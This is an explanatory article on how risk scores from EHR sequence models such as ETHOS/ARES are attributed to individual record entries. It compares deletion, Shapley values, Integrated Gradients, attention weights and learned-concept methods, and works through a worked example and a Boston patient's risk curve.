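# Explaining clinical risk scores by attributing risk to individual entries in a patient's record

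## Patient records as sequences and the risk scores computed from them

An electronic health record is a hospital's running file of a patient's diagnoses, drugs, test results and procedures, with the time of each. Hospitals have long used a few items from this record to estimate which patients are about to deteriorate. Some newer models process most of the record in time order and output the probability that the patient will die or go to intensive care. Clinicians often ask where this probability came from. The usual answer is an attribution, which gives each entry in the record a number for how much it raised or lowered the risk compared with some alternative, such as the same record without that entry.

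In *Foundation model of electronic medical records for adaptive risk estimation*, Renc, Grzeszczyk and colleagues (2025) give the example of a patient who came to the emergency department of a Boston hospital and later died. Their system, ARES (Adaptive Risk Estimation System), recomputes several risks as new entries arrive. Near the end of the record, the estimated risk of admission to intensive care jumps to almost 1.0 at an entry marked on the display, 0BH17EZ, the code for inserting a breathing tube into the trachea.

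A clinician could interpret this jump in several ways. It may mean only that the estimate changed when the code was added, or that the patient had become much sicker, that the tube did harm, or that somebody should now act (though the paper warns that jumps like this one come too late to guide treatment). The highlighted code looks the same on the screen in each case. Telling these cases apart takes some knowledge of how a record is turned into a sequence and how a risk score is computed from it.

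### From record to tokens

The ARES risk system is built on ETHOS (Enhanced Transformer for Health Outcome Simulation), a model the same group had introduced a year earlier. Both use MIMIC-IV, a research database of de-identified records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, covering 2008 to 2019. The ETHOS paper, *Zero Shot Health Trajectory Prediction Using Transformer* (Renc, Jia and colleagues, 2024), used twelve tables, including admissions, intensive care stays, laboratory tests, prescriptions, procedures and diagnoses. It kept only the 200 most common laboratory tests, which make up 95 per cent of those performed. ARES added the emergency department's tables, with triage data and vital signs. Neither version includes free-text notes or scans, so the model has no access to anything a doctor recorded only in prose.

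A transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, processes a sequence of tokens, which are symbols from a fixed list. In a chatbot, each token is a word or a piece of one, and software learns the pieces from text. ETHOS uses hand-written rules instead, as Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, which reused the ETHOS tokeniser to test whether such models memorise patients. The rules turn each entry in a patient's record into one to seven tokens from a list of about 4,500.

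A test result, such as a lactate, becomes two tokens, one for the test and one for the tenth of the distribution that contains the value. In the Boston patient's record these are LAB-50813 and Q9, meaning a lactate between the 80th and 90th percentiles. Two results for the same test get the same tokens if they fall in the same tenth, so the model doesn't receive the exact values. The cut-points come from the training data, so the second token records where a result ranks among this hospital's results, which is not quite the same as whether a doctor would call it abnormal. Renc and colleagues chose ten bins in the 2024 paper because, they argue, clinically important changes tend to be large, of 10 or 20 per cent.

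The rules convert time to tokens in a similar way. A token between two entries stands for the gap, with one token for 5 to 15 minutes, another for 15 to 45 minutes, and so on up to six months, for a total of 19 in the ARES version. Gaps under five minutes get no token. The rules then discard the original timestamps. Some entries lacked a precise timestamp in the source data. The laboratory table gives a chart time for each result, but the procedure table gives only a chart date. The billing group that the hospital assigns to each stay has no time at all, so the team placed it just after discharge.

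Each code is split into meaningful tokens. A drug or diagnosis code yields up to three, ordered from the broad class to the detail, while a procedure code yields seven, one per character. In the procedure code 0BH17EZ, the B stands for the respiratory system, the H for insertion, the 1 for the trachea, and the later characters for the route and the device. The Boston patient's risk jumped at the H, when the sequence specified an insertion in the respiratory system but not yet the trachea. A highlight can therefore fall on a single character of a code, and somebody has to translate it back into an entry that a clinician would recognise.

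In *Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained eight versions of one transformer on records from a children's hospital in Toronto, changing only the rules for turning records into tokens. Fusing a test and its value into a single token ("glucose, third tenth") gave better predictions on 73 of 74 tasks than splitting them as ETHOS does. With split tokens, the model has to learn that a high-value token means different things after glucose and after creatinine. Including tokens for elapsed time gave slightly worse predictions than giving the model only the order of events. The gains were small, and the team tested classifiers, not simulations of the kind ETHOS runs. The choice of tokens also determines what an attribution can assign risk to. In some of the team's versions, a single blood test appears separately as an order, a specimen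 collection and a result, each at its own time. Delphi, the model in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, uses sparser sequences that hold little besides first diagnoses, the patient's age at each, and death.

A patient's timeline is the sequence of their tokens in time order, up to the moment of prediction. The ARES team started from 299,721 patients, dropped those with no usable data, and ended with 285,622 timelines containing about 357 million tokens. According to Renc, Grzeszczyk and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the ARES paper, laboratory tests and value bins make up three in five of these tokens, while procedure codes, including the one for the breathing tube, make up little more than one in a hundred. The median timeline has 323 tokens and the longest has 221,122. ETHOS takes in 2,048 tokens at once, which covers the whole history of most patients,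 but the older part of a very long record is left out and cannot influence the estimate.

### Points, probabilities and simulated futures

The simplest way to compute a risk from a patient's record is with a points table, such as the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which is widely used in British hospitals and elsewhere. The Royal College of Physicians' *The NEWS scoring system* (2017) assigns 0 to 3 points to each of six bedside measurements, depending on how far it is from normal, and adds 2 points if the patient is on supplementary oxygen. For example, a fully alert patient (0 points) on oxygen (2) scores 10 with a breathing rate of 23 per minute (2), an oxygen saturation of 93 per cent (2), a systolic blood pressure of 105 (1), a pulse of 115 (2) and a temperature of 38.4 °C (1). A companion chart, *NEWS thresholds and triggers* (2017), prescribes an urgent or emergency response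 at 7 or more.

Attribution needs no special method here. The pulse contributed 2 points relative to a pulse in the normal range, and the same pulse would contribute 2 points in any other patient. This explains only how the score was calculated. The 2 points for oxygen, for example, reflect a treatment the staff gave, and they would not remove the mask to lower the score.

A classifier learns from past patients how to weigh the record, and outputs one probability for one question. Renc and colleagues compared ARES with a classifier called MEDS-Tab, which flattens the record into a table. For each code, over each of several time windows, it computes a count, sum, minimum and maximum, so one column might hold the highest lactate of the past day. XGBoost, a program that builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before, then learns to predict death from these columns.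 Answering a question about intensive care requires a second model. The model does not show a list of points that adds up to its output, say 0.12, because a tree may use the lactate column only when some other column is low, so lactate's contribution depends on the rest of the row.

ETHOS is trained across the whole dataset to predict the next token from the tokens so far, not to answer a specific risk question. It outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. To estimate a risk, the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the timeline, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. It repeats this until it reaches a stopping point, such as a discharge token or a death token. The result is one simulated future for the patient, with events such as a potassium test, a value in the fifth decile, a three-hour gap and a transfer. The software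 then returns to the same starting point and generates another. *Medical world models in healthcare* (2026), a review, groups ETHOS with several other models that generate timelines in this way, including Foresight, CoMET and Delphi-2M.

If the patient dies in M of N simulated futures, the estimated risk of death is M/N. The first version of ETHOS used 20 futures, so its estimate could take only 21 different values. ARES uses at least 100. The expected value of the estimate is the model's own probability of death, and the estimate varies less as N grows. With 7 deaths in 100 futures, the estimate is 7 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 3 to 14 per cent. This interval accounts only for sampling error, not for any difference between the simulated futures and what happens to real patients.

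ARES uses the same batch of simulated futures to estimate the risk of death, of intensive care admission, of a stay beyond ten days, and of any of the three. These estimates are consistent with one another because a simulated patient who dies on day 8 cannot also stay beyond ten days. ARES assigns each probability to one of five levels, with level 1 covering 0 to 20 per cent.

Estimating risk by counting the simulated futures that contain an event gives coarse scores and takes a lot of computing time. In *Efficient Generative Prediction for EHR Foundation Models*, Solo, McDermott and colleagues (2026) calculate that, for an event that strikes one patient in 10,000, a patient at ten times the average risk gets a higher score than an average patient only about 9 per cent of the time with 100 futures each, because both nearly always score zero. They also estimate that the original ARES code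 would need more than 1,500 hours on a high-end graphics processor for a full set of predictions. Their alternative uses the probability p that the model assigns to the death token at every step of a simulated future, whether or not that token is drawn. They forbid the death token, let the future run to its end, and compute the risk as 1 minus the product of all the (1 − p) terms. With this method, ten futures predicted death as well as 100 did with counting.

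They also noticed that the ARES code leaves dropout on during simulation. Dropout is a training technique that disables parts of the network at random, so the model does not give exactly the same next-token probabilities each time it runs on the same timeline. Anyone comparing the risk before and after a single entry must account for this noise as well as the sampling noise.

ETHOS has nothing like the NEWS column of points. *Evaluation and Comparison of Latent Health Risk Prediction Models for Clinical Triage* (Roberts, Pelkonen and colleagues, 2026), a study protocol that Renc co-authored, describes the reasoning behind ETHOS's scores as "not directly inspectable". Anyone who wants to attribute a share of the risk to 0BH17EZ has to choose a method and a comparison and compute the share from outside the model. ARES does this by restarting the simulations at earlier tokens and plotting how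 the risk changes.

### How well the estimates rank patients

The standard measure of accuracy for all these scores is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For a score that predicts death, it is the probability that the model gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The ARES preprint compares ETHOS with MEDS-Tab on predictions made at hospital admission.

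| Outcome | Share of admissions | ETHOS | MEDS-Tab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 1.85% | 0.936 | 0.887 |
| Intensive care admission | 15.44% | 0.927 | 0.918 |
| Prolonged stay | 9.01% | 0.849 | 0.815 |
| Any of these | 20.39% | 0.899 | 0.879 |

For death the gap is considerable, with ETHOS putting about 49 more of every 1,000 such pairs in the right order. For intensive care admission, the risk that jumped in the Boston case, the gap is 9 in 1,000, so decision trees using a table of counts do nearly as well as simulating the future. The figures held up fairly well when Solo and colleagues reran the pipeline on a newer release of MIMIC-IV and got 0.925 for death and 0.924 for intensive care, though one researcher, Matthew McDermott, belongs to both teams. Both sets of results come from the same Boston hospital, and Renc and colleagues expect the model to need retraining before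 use elsewhere.

The margin over NEWS is much wider. For death or transfer to intensive care within 12 hours of triage, the preprint reports an AUROC of 0.638 for NEWS and 0.937 for ETHOS. The comparison is uneven because NEWS uses a handful of bedside measurements, while ETHOS uses the patient's history. A small neural network from an existing benchmark reached 0.888 on the same task and MEDS-Tab reached 0.814, so MEDS-Tab is not always the strongest baseline.

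An AUROC measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, but doesn't show whether a risk of 0.4 means 40 patients in 100. To check this, Renc and colleagues compare predicted with observed frequencies and report a Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if it didn't). They class their score of 0.014 for death as excellent. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that gave every patient the average risk of 1.85 per cent would already score about 0.018.

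When an outcome is rare, most alarms can be false even if the AUROC is high. On the 12-hour task, ETHOS flagged about 86 per cent of the patients who later had the bad outcome and about 14 per cent of the rest. Of 10,000 admissions, 185 end in death in hospital. If ETHOS predicted these deaths equally well, it would flag 159 of the patients who die and about 1,370 who survive, so about one flagged patient in ten would die.

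## Dividing a risk score among the entries in the record

An AUROC describes a model over thousands of patients. A clinician with one flagged patient wants to know which entries put the risk where it is. Suppose that two recent entries matter to the estimate that this patient will die in hospital. One is a high lactate, often a sign that the tissues are short of oxygen, and the other is a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Running the model on four versions of the record gives these (invented) results:

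| Version of the record | Estimated risk of death |
|---|---|
| Neither entry | 5% |
| High lactate only | 15% |
| Vasopressor only | 25% |
| Both entries | 30% |

The patient's real record contains both entries, so the estimate is 30 per cent. The lactate adds 10 points to a record without the vasopressor and 5 points to a record with it, and both figures are correct. They differ because an attribution is the difference between two risks, one for the patient's record and one for a comparison record, called the baseline. NEWS also has a baseline, which is the normal range for each measurement. For a sequence model, somebody has to choose the baseline, and a coloured highlight on a screen doesn't show which one they chose.

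### Deleting an entry

The most direct method is to delete an entry, run the model again and subtract:

credit for entry i = f(record) − f(record without i)

Deleting the lactate lowers the risk from 30 to 25 per cent, so the lactate gets 5 points. Deleting the vasopressor lowers it from 30 to 15, so the vasopressor gets 15. These add up to 20 points, but the two entries together raised the risk by 25. Deletion misses the other 5 because both entries are signs of a failing circulation. Each adds less to the risk when the other is already in the record, and deletion measures each one only with the other present.

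The total can also come out too high. If a patient's risk were 5 per cent with one or neither of two drugs and 30 per cent with both, deletion would give each drug the full 25 points, for a total of 50 points when the drugs together raised the risk by only 25.

Duplicates cause more trouble in practice, because hospital records often hold the same fact twice. Suppose the vasopressor appears once as a prescription and once as a dose given, and the model returns the same risk whether it has one of these entries or both. Deleting either one alone leaves the risk unchanged, so each gets zero points. The lactate, with its 5 points, then looks like the only entry that matters.

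Deleting an entry also requires choosing which of its tokens to remove or replace. The lactate in the Boston patient's record was two tokens, LAB-50813 and Q9. Removing both compares the patient with one whose lactate nobody measured, while replacing Q9 with Q5 compares the patient with one whose lactate was middling. These patients may well have different risks, since a reassuring result is information too. If the risk with the vasopressor and a middling lactate were 22 per cent, the lactate would get 8 points instead of 5. Removing Q9 alone would leave a test with no result, which almost never occurs in the training data, so there is little reason to trust the model's output in that case.

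This method needs one extra run per entry, or per token. The median ARES timeline has 323 tokens, so it would need 323 extra runs, each simulating at least 100 futures. Even then, noise hides small effects. With 100 futures for each version of the record, the difference between risks of 30 and 25 per cent has a standard error of about 6 points, which is larger than the difference itself. Reducing the error to 1 point would take about 4,000 futures per version.

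### Shapley values

Shapley values make the credits add up. Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide the winnings of a game among players who had won it together, and in a risk model the entries take the place of the players. The calculation starts from the baseline, adds the entries one at a time, and credits each with the rise in risk when it joins. If the lactate joins first, it gets 10 points and the vasopressor gets 15. If the vasopressor joins first, it gets 20 and the lactate gets 5. The Shapley value is the average over both orders, 7.5 points for the lactate and 17.5 for the vasopressor, and these sum to 25. (Crediting each entry with the change at its arrival in the record, as the ARES plot does, amounts to using one order only.)

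For a record with a set N of n entries, the value for entry i is

φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here v(S) is the model's risk for a record that holds only the entries in S, with the baseline in place of the rest. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the entries in S come before i. With two entries, both fractions are one half. The credits add up to the patient's risk minus the baseline risk because the steps in every order do.

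Shapley's rule splits the 5 points of overlap equally, taking 2.5 points from each entry. This split is a convention that nothing about the patient or the model requires. A display could instead show three numbers, 10 for the lactate, 20 for the vasopressor and minus 5 for the two together, which would be more informative but harder to read.

Requiring the credits to add up also does not determine which baseline to use. Suppose the patient is compared with a group in which half have neither entry and half are already on a vasopressor. Against the patients with neither entry, the credits are 7.5 for the lactate and 17.5 for the vasopressor, as before. Against the patients on the drug, the vasopressor gets zero, because both records contain it, and the lactate gets 5. The averages are 6.25 for the lactate and 8.75 for the vasopressor. The vasopressor's credit is half what it was, although the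 patient and the model are the same. If the comparison group came from a unit where every patient is on a vasopressor, that credit would be zero.

The main practical problem is the amount of computation. The formula needs the model's output for every subset of entries, and 323 tokens have more than 10⁹⁷ subsets, so software samples subsets or masks tokens in blocks. Many of the sampled records are also impossible, such as one with an infusion but no admission, or one in which a breathing tube is removed but never inserted. The model still returns a risk for each of these records, and the average includes those risks.

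The best-known use on disease histories is in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, which trained a transformer called Delphi-2M on 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a large British research cohort. The paper masked one or several tokens of a person's history at a time and used PartitionExplainer, a program that works on nested blocks of tokens, to combine the resulting changes in output. It replaced a masked diagnosis with a "no event" token, which appeared often in the training data. Sex has no neutral value, so the paper replaced a masked sex token with the token for the opposite sex. The credit for being male therefore compares a man with a woman who has the same history, while the credit for gallstones compares having that diagnosis with having no event in its place.

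For one participant, a series of digestive diagnoses had raised the predicted rate of pancreatic cancer 19-fold just before the cancer was diagnosed at age 68. The cancer diagnosis then raised the predicted death rate almost ten thousandfold. These effects are multiples because the team added contributions on a logarithmic scale, and adding logarithms multiplies the rates. The choice of scale also affects each entry's share. In the lactate example, using the logarithm of the odds gives the lactate a factor of 2.1 and the vasopressor a factor of 3.9. The lactate's share of the total rises from 30 to 35 per cent, although the four risks are unchanged.

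Some of the risk attributed to entries in Delphi-2M reflects how UK Biobank collected its data. Its diagnoses come from family doctors, hospitals, registries and the participants themselves, and not every source was available for every person. For diseases that appear only in hospital records, the predicted rate was on average ten times higher in people whose history already held other hospital records. The Shapley values showed the same pattern, with diagnoses from one source having more influence on other diagnoses from that source. Part of the risk attributed to a hospital diagnosis may therefore come from the person having hospital data at all. Smoking, alcohol and body-mass entries were all dated at recruitment, which is also when the death rate jumped from zero, because nobody could join the study after dying. To keep the model from attributing that jump to smoking, the team shifted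 these entries at random, by up to 20 years earlier or 40 years later, and thinks this probably weakened their real effects too. The team warns against treating any of the model's dependencies as causes that one could act on to change a person's future health.

Shapley values divide credit among the units in the record, and one drug can be recorded as several units. In *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records*, Du, Adamek and colleagues (2026) predict worsening asthma from data in which albuterol, the common reliever inhaler for asthma, appears under multiple codes from two American drug-coding systems, RxNorm and NDC. Their list of top predictors ranks the codes separately, and they advise reading them together.

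In the lactate example, suppose the vasopressor appears under several codes, any one of which has the drug's full effect. With two codes, each gets 9.2 points and the lactate gets 6.7. With four codes, each gets 4.75 and the lactate gets 6, so the lactate ranks first even though the drug's codes together get 19 of the 25 points. Adding up the four codes' points afterwards mostly fixes this, but treating the codes as a single entry before the calculation fixes it fully and returns the drug to 17.5. The breathing tube in the Boston record has the same problem within a single code, because the code's seven characters are seven tokens.

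### Integrated Gradients on token embeddings

Integrated Gradients needs far fewer runs. It moves the input gradually from the baseline to the patient's record and, along the way, adds up how steeply the output responds to each part of the input. For input x, baseline b and model F, the credit for part i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the patient's record. The credits add up to F(x) − F(b), as Shapley values do. In practice the software replaces the integral with a sum over a fixed number of steps. Du and colleagues chose the method for this reason, since the number of runs doesn't grow with the length of the record, though each run still takes longer on a longer one.

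A code can't change gradually from absent to present, the way a pulse can rise from 80 to 115. The documentation of PyHealth, an open-source library for clinical prediction models, gives the example of a diabetes code that is number 245 in the vocabulary. A quarter of the way from a baseline of 0, the input would be code number 61.25, which doesn't exist. The method therefore works on embeddings, which can take in-between values. An embedding is the list of numbers that a transformer learns for a token and uses in place of it. The software computes a credit for each number in a token's embedding and adds these up to get the token's credit.

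To see what this does in the example, give each entry a dial that runs from 0 (baseline) to 1 (fully present), with a for the lactate and b for the vasopressor. The simplest formula that fits all four risks in the table, in percentage points, is

F = 5 + 10a + 20b − 5ab

As both dials turn together from 0 to 1, the slope for the lactate falls from 10 to 5 and the slope for the vasopressor falls from 20 to 15. Their averages, 7.5 and 17.5, are the Shapley values. Replacing the last term with 5a²b still fits the table exactly but changes the credits to 6.7 and 18.3. Two models can agree on every possible record and still get different attributions, because the method depends on how they behave between records. No patient's record contains half a vasopressor token, and nothing in training ensures that the model behaves sensibly on such inputs.

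The output also has to vary smoothly. An ARES risk is a count of simulated deaths, which changes in jumps, so the method is better suited to a classifier or to the probability of a single next token.

The baseline is harder to choose here than for deletion. Du and colleagues used an embedding of all zeros, a common choice that does not correspond to any token. If a model gave such an input a risk of 12 per cent, there would be 18 points to divide instead of 25, and no clinician could say what kind of patient the 12 per cent described. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, argue against zero baselines for medical images and for manometry, which measures pressure in the gullet. A zero in a scan may mean air. In manometry, low pressure can be the disease itself, because the muscle has stopped contracting. The formula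 multiplies by the difference between input and baseline, so any part of the input that equals the baseline gets no credit, even if the diagnosis depends on it.

A popular remedy, Expected Gradients, averages over many baselines drawn from the training data. Geiger and colleagues object that this still evaluates the model on unrealistic mixtures of unrelated patients. They instead used a generative model to produce a healthy version of the same patient's image, which served as the baseline. On three medical datasets, none of which consisted of codes, the resulting attributions were more faithful and more closely tied to the disease than those from the usual baselines. The equivalent baseline for a record would be the same patient with a normal lactate and no vasopressor. This is hard to construct because removing the vasopressor leaves behind the frequent blood-pressure readings that go with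 it, and a convincing counterfactual would have to change those as well.

Amirahmadi, Etminani and Ohlsson (2026) deal with code sequences directly in *Group-Sparse Manifold-Aware Integrated Gradients for Multimodal Transformers on EHR Trajectories*. Their baseline is the mean input embedding over the validation patients, the group set aside for tuning the model. They call it manifold-aware because points on the path from it to a real record stay closer to the model's typical input sequences. They tested it on new heart failure in MIMIC-IV and on early death in a second dataset, MDC. Removing the highest-ranked tokens changed the prediction more than with conventional baselines, and keeping only those tokens preserved it better, so the ranking was more faithful to the model. However, the mean embedding blends many codes, so each token's credit comes from a comparison with an averaged record,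 not with a healthy person. A token whose embedding lies near the average will also tend to get little credit.

They also object that Integrated Gradients spreads small credits over nearly every token. Their group-sparse version keeps the straight path from baseline to record but changes the pace along it, setting α = tᶿ as t runs evenly from 0 to 1. A θ above 1 puts more of the steps near the baseline, and a θ below 1 puts more near the record. For each patient, they use the θ that gives the lowest ℓ2,1 norm, which is the sum of the Euclidean lengths of the tokens' credit vectors. With one number per token, credits of +20, +12 and −7 have a norm of 39, while +17.5 and +7.5 have a norm of 25, although both sets sum to 25. Choosing the lowest norm therefore favours explanations in which credits cancel out less. The group-sparse version lowered the norm by 9 to 18 per cent, with almost no change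 in the two tests of faithfulness.

The exact integral along a path doesn't depend on the pace, so with enough steps, properly weighted, every θ would give the same credits. The gain must come from how a limited number of steps approximates the integral, so the method chooses the tidiest of several approximations. Amirahmadi and colleagues also describe the explanations as actionable, but neither sparsity nor faithfulness measures whether a clinician could act on them.

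### Attention weights

The attribution method that needs the least computation uses the model's own attention weights. At each step, a transformer gives every earlier token a weight and mixes the information from those tokens in proportion. The weights add up to 1, and a display can colour the tokens by weight without running the model again. Older clinical models also used attention, and some of the first attempts to explain predictions from whole records relied on it.

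Attention weights are not shares of the risk. If a model gives the lactate a weight of 0.6 and the vasopressor 0.4, it doesn't follow that they contributed 15 and 10 of the 25 points. A weight can't be negative, so it can't show that an entry lowered the risk, and it doesn't measure a difference from any baseline. It also applies to a position in the network, and after the first layer each position already contains information from other tokens.

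Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016), in *RETAIN*, designed a model to get around some of this. RETAIN works backwards through a patient's visits, starting from the latest, which they compare to the way a doctor goes through a chart. One network computes a weight α for each visit, and another computes a set of weights β for the contents of each visit. The weighted visits then go straight into the prediction, with no further mixing. The contribution of code k in visit j is therefore

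ω = αⱼ W(βⱼ ⊙ eₖ) xⱼₖ

where eₖ is the code's embedding, ⊙ multiplies two lists element by element, W converts the result into a score for the outcome, and xⱼₖ is 1 if the code is present. The visit weight is only one factor. If a visit with a high lactate has a weight of 0.8 and the rest of the formula comes to 0.5, the lactate contributes 0.4. If a visit with a vasopressor has a weight of 0.2 and the rest comes to 4, the vasopressor contributes 0.8, twice as much from a quarter of the attention. Choi and colleagues note that α alone shows which visit mattered but not why.

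They tested RETAIN on predicting heart failure from the records of 263,683 patients of Sutter Health, a Californian hospital system, and it was about as accurate as the less transparent recurrent networks of the time. However, the formula holds α and β fixed, although both depend on the record. Deleting the lactate would therefore also change the weight on every other visit, which the contribution doesn't include. RETAIN is also less accurate than newer models. For predicting intensive care admission on a public benchmark, Du and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.65 for RETAIN and 0.80 for their own transformer.

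Rajkomar, Oren and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable and accurate deep learning with electronic health records*, applied the idea to much larger records, including free-text notes, from two American university hospitals. In one example, the record of a woman with metastatic breast cancer held 175,639 tokens 24 hours after admission. The model estimated her risk of death at 19.9 per cent, compared with 9.3 per cent from a conventional score, and she died ten days after admission. The highlighted tokens included fluid and infection around the lungs, antibiotics, a nursing score for the risk of pressure ulcers, and "pleurx", the brand name of a small chest tube.

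The highlights came from attention models that the team had trained separately on each type of data, because the same fact often appears in several places, such as a drug order that a note also mentions. The paper's accuracy figures are for a different model, which combined three kinds of model. The highlights look convincing, and a doctor would probably have picked out many of the same items. Rajkomar and colleagues call the case a proof of concept and say that its clinical usefulness needs more research.

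In *Limitations of Deep Learning Attention Mechanisms in Clinical Research* (2020), Kim, Lee and colleagues trained four attention models to identify diabetes in eight years of Korean national survey data, and compared the attention weights with the strength of each variable's statistical association with diabetes. All four models predicted very well, but their weights agreed poorly with the associations. Kim and colleagues advise against using attention to judge the importance of variables in clinical settings. Their test measures plausibility more than faithfulness, since a model may rely on a combination of variables that are each only weakly associated with diabetes. Even so, a clinician who read the weights as a list of risk factors would have been misled.

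### Learned concepts

The methods described so far assign credit to entries, but a clinician may see the lactate and the vasopressor as evidence of the same thing, shock. Several research groups try to find such concepts inside the network and credit those instead. If the example model had an internal feature that responded to both entries, and switching that feature off lowered the risk from 30 to 6 per cent, "shock" would get 24 of the 25 points. The overlap between the two entries would no longer matter, because both would activate the same feature.

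In an early approach, researchers choose a concept, collect records that show it and records that don't, find the direction in the network's internal activations that separates the two groups, and measure how the risk score changes along it. *Concept-based Model Explanations for Electronic Health Records* extended this method from images to time-ordered data from intensive care. The records without the concept are the baseline, so a different baseline would give a different direction.

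Sparse autoencoders work without a list of concepts. *Glyph* (2026) gives the usual reason for needing them, which is that a single number inside a clinical model typically mixes several unrelated clinical concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild those numbers from a large dictionary of features, with only a few active for any one patient. This limit tends to make each feature represent one recognisable thing. The standard version tends to produce only narrow features and miss the broad ones, a failure known as feature splitting. In an attribution, this would recreate the albuterol problem inside the network, because the credit for "kidney disease" would be divided among many small features. *Glyph* trains nested dictionaries, so that a short list of features has to capture the broad concepts before longer lists add detail.

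*Probing Clinical Concepts in an EHR Foundation Model via Sparse Autoencoders*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, trained such autoencoders on a transformer for MIMIC-IV records, the same database that ETHOS uses. A language model then described each feature. Together, the features classified conditions differently from the standard ICD classification of diseases, and some single features matched known clinical syndromes. Some also lined up with diagnosis groups that the team had held back. In a second test, the team overwrote the activity of one feature and measured the effect on features further along. This applies deletion to a feature instead of a record entry, with the overwritten value as the baseline.

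A feature can be stable and easy to name without describing the patient's health. In *TRAIL-UKB*, Antal, Csutora and colleagues (2026) catalogued 7,712 features of a transformer for disease histories and found both clinical patterns and recording artefacts. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) cites earlier work showing that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features, so a risk attributed to "shock" using one autoencoder could be attributed to two or three other features using another.

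*INTERVenE* (Oded and Shahar, 2026) puts clinical concepts into the transformer's input. The software first converts raw measurements from diabetic patients in MIMIC-IV into named states and trends, such as "high glucose" or "falling glucose", using 159 definitions that experts wrote. Every token the transformer processes therefore has a clinical name. Replacing the expert definitions with simple statistical bins left the accuracy about the same, which suggests that the definitions are mainly useful for explanation. However, someone has to write new definitions for each new disease, and the model can't use any measurement that lacks one.

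To credit the tokens, Oded and Shahar fit a sparse transcoder to each layer. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to imitate what a layer does to its input, as a surrogate model does for a whole network. They attach it in such a way that the predictions stay exactly the same and only the gradients pass through it. The credit for token t is

Σ over layers L and features j of f_L(t, j) × ∂risk/∂f_L(t, j)

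or the activity of each feature times the slope of the risk with respect to it. Unlike Integrated Gradients, this uses only the slope at the patient's actual record. In the lactate example, that kind of calculation on the dials gives 5 and 15 points, the same as deletion, and again 5 points are missing. An influence that passes through two layers can also count in both. Oded and Shahar accordingly describe the scores as local sensitivities of the fitted model, which don't describe the patient's physiology or fully account for any one prediction.

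The main result is an average over 300 test patients. A severely low level of albumin, a blood protein, is a well-known marker of poor prognosis, and it received the largest positive credit for death, followed by raised liver enzymes and rising bicarbonate. Falling liver enzymes and long-acting insulin injected under the skin received negative credits. These results are medically plausible, but an average can look sensible even when the credits for many individual patients do not, and a clinician treating a patient sees only that patient's credits.

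## Following the risk as each entry arrives

Deletion, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients start from the complete record and divide up its risk. A simpler method goes through the record from the beginning, recomputes the risk after every token, and gives each token the change that came with it:

credit for token t = r(t) − r(t − 1)

where r(t) is the model's risk for the record up to and including token t. ARES draws its risk curves this way, since its simulations can start from any earlier token as easily as from the latest one.

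This method uses only the order in which entries appear in the record, whereas Shapley values average over all possible orders. In the lactate example, the lactate gets 10 points if it came back before the vasopressor and 5 if it came back after. The two credits add up to the 25-point rise in both cases, because the risk after the first entry is added in the first credit and subtracted in the second.

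Using the real order has some advantages. Apart from codes cut off halfway, the model runs only on records that existed at some point in the patient's stay, so there are no infusions without an admission. If the same fact appears twice, such as a vasopressor prescription followed by the dose, the prescription gets the credit and the dose gets none, whereas deletion gives both zero. Tokens are also easy to group, because the credits of the seven tokens in a procedure code add up to exactly what the code would get as a single entry, which isn't generally true of Shapley values.

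The main disadvantage is that an entry's credit depends on what came before it. Where two entries overlap, as the lactate and the vasopressor do, the earlier one gets the shared part. Where two drugs raise the risk only in combination, the later one gets the whole increase. The credit also never changes afterwards. Suppose a lactate added 10 points on Monday and three normal results followed. Deleting Monday's result on Thursday might not change the risk, but its credit would still be 10. Arrival credits therefore explain how the estimate reached its present value, and deletion is needed to show which entries that value depends on. When a record is too long for ETHOS to process at once, each new token also pushes out the oldest one, and any resulting change in risk is credited to the new token.

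### The Boston patient's curve

Renc and colleagues plot the Boston patient's risk over nearly 1,000 tokens before death. Separate lines show the risk of each of the three outcomes and the composite risk of any of them. The main axis counts tokens, so an hour with many entries takes up more of it than a night with few. Tokens for elapsed time also get credit, so three hours without an entry can raise or lower the risk.

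| Token | What it records | What happens to the risk |
|---|---|---|
| LAB-50813 | A lactate test | Composite risk rises from 0.41 to 0.56 |
| Q9 | A result between the 80th and 90th percentiles | Composite risk returns to about 0.41 |
| H, in 0BH17EZ | An insertion in the respiratory system | Intensive care risk rises to almost 1.0 |
| 5A12012 | Another procedure | Risk of death rises to about 0.25 |

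The H in the breathing tube's code receives nearly all the attribution for the tube. The characters after it add little, presumably because a tube in the trachea is the most likely continuation after the H. The tube did not raise the risk of death.

The next code, 5A12012, raised the estimated risk of death more visibly than any other token. Renc and colleagues print it without a translation, and a reader might take it for mechanical ventilation, which usually follows the insertion of a breathing tube, but it records CPR. AAPC's *Performance of Cardiac Output, Single, Manual 5A12012*, a page from an American association of medical coders, gives the official description, and another lookup page, *Performance of Cardiac Output, Single, Manual*, shows that the procedure index lists the code under external chest compression.

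As the risk of death rose, the risk of intensive care fell, because a patient who dies first is never admitted there. The composite risk was already close to 1.0 after the tube, so it could barely rise further. Attributing the composite risk would therefore give the chest compressions a score of about zero, while attributing the risk of death would rank them highest.

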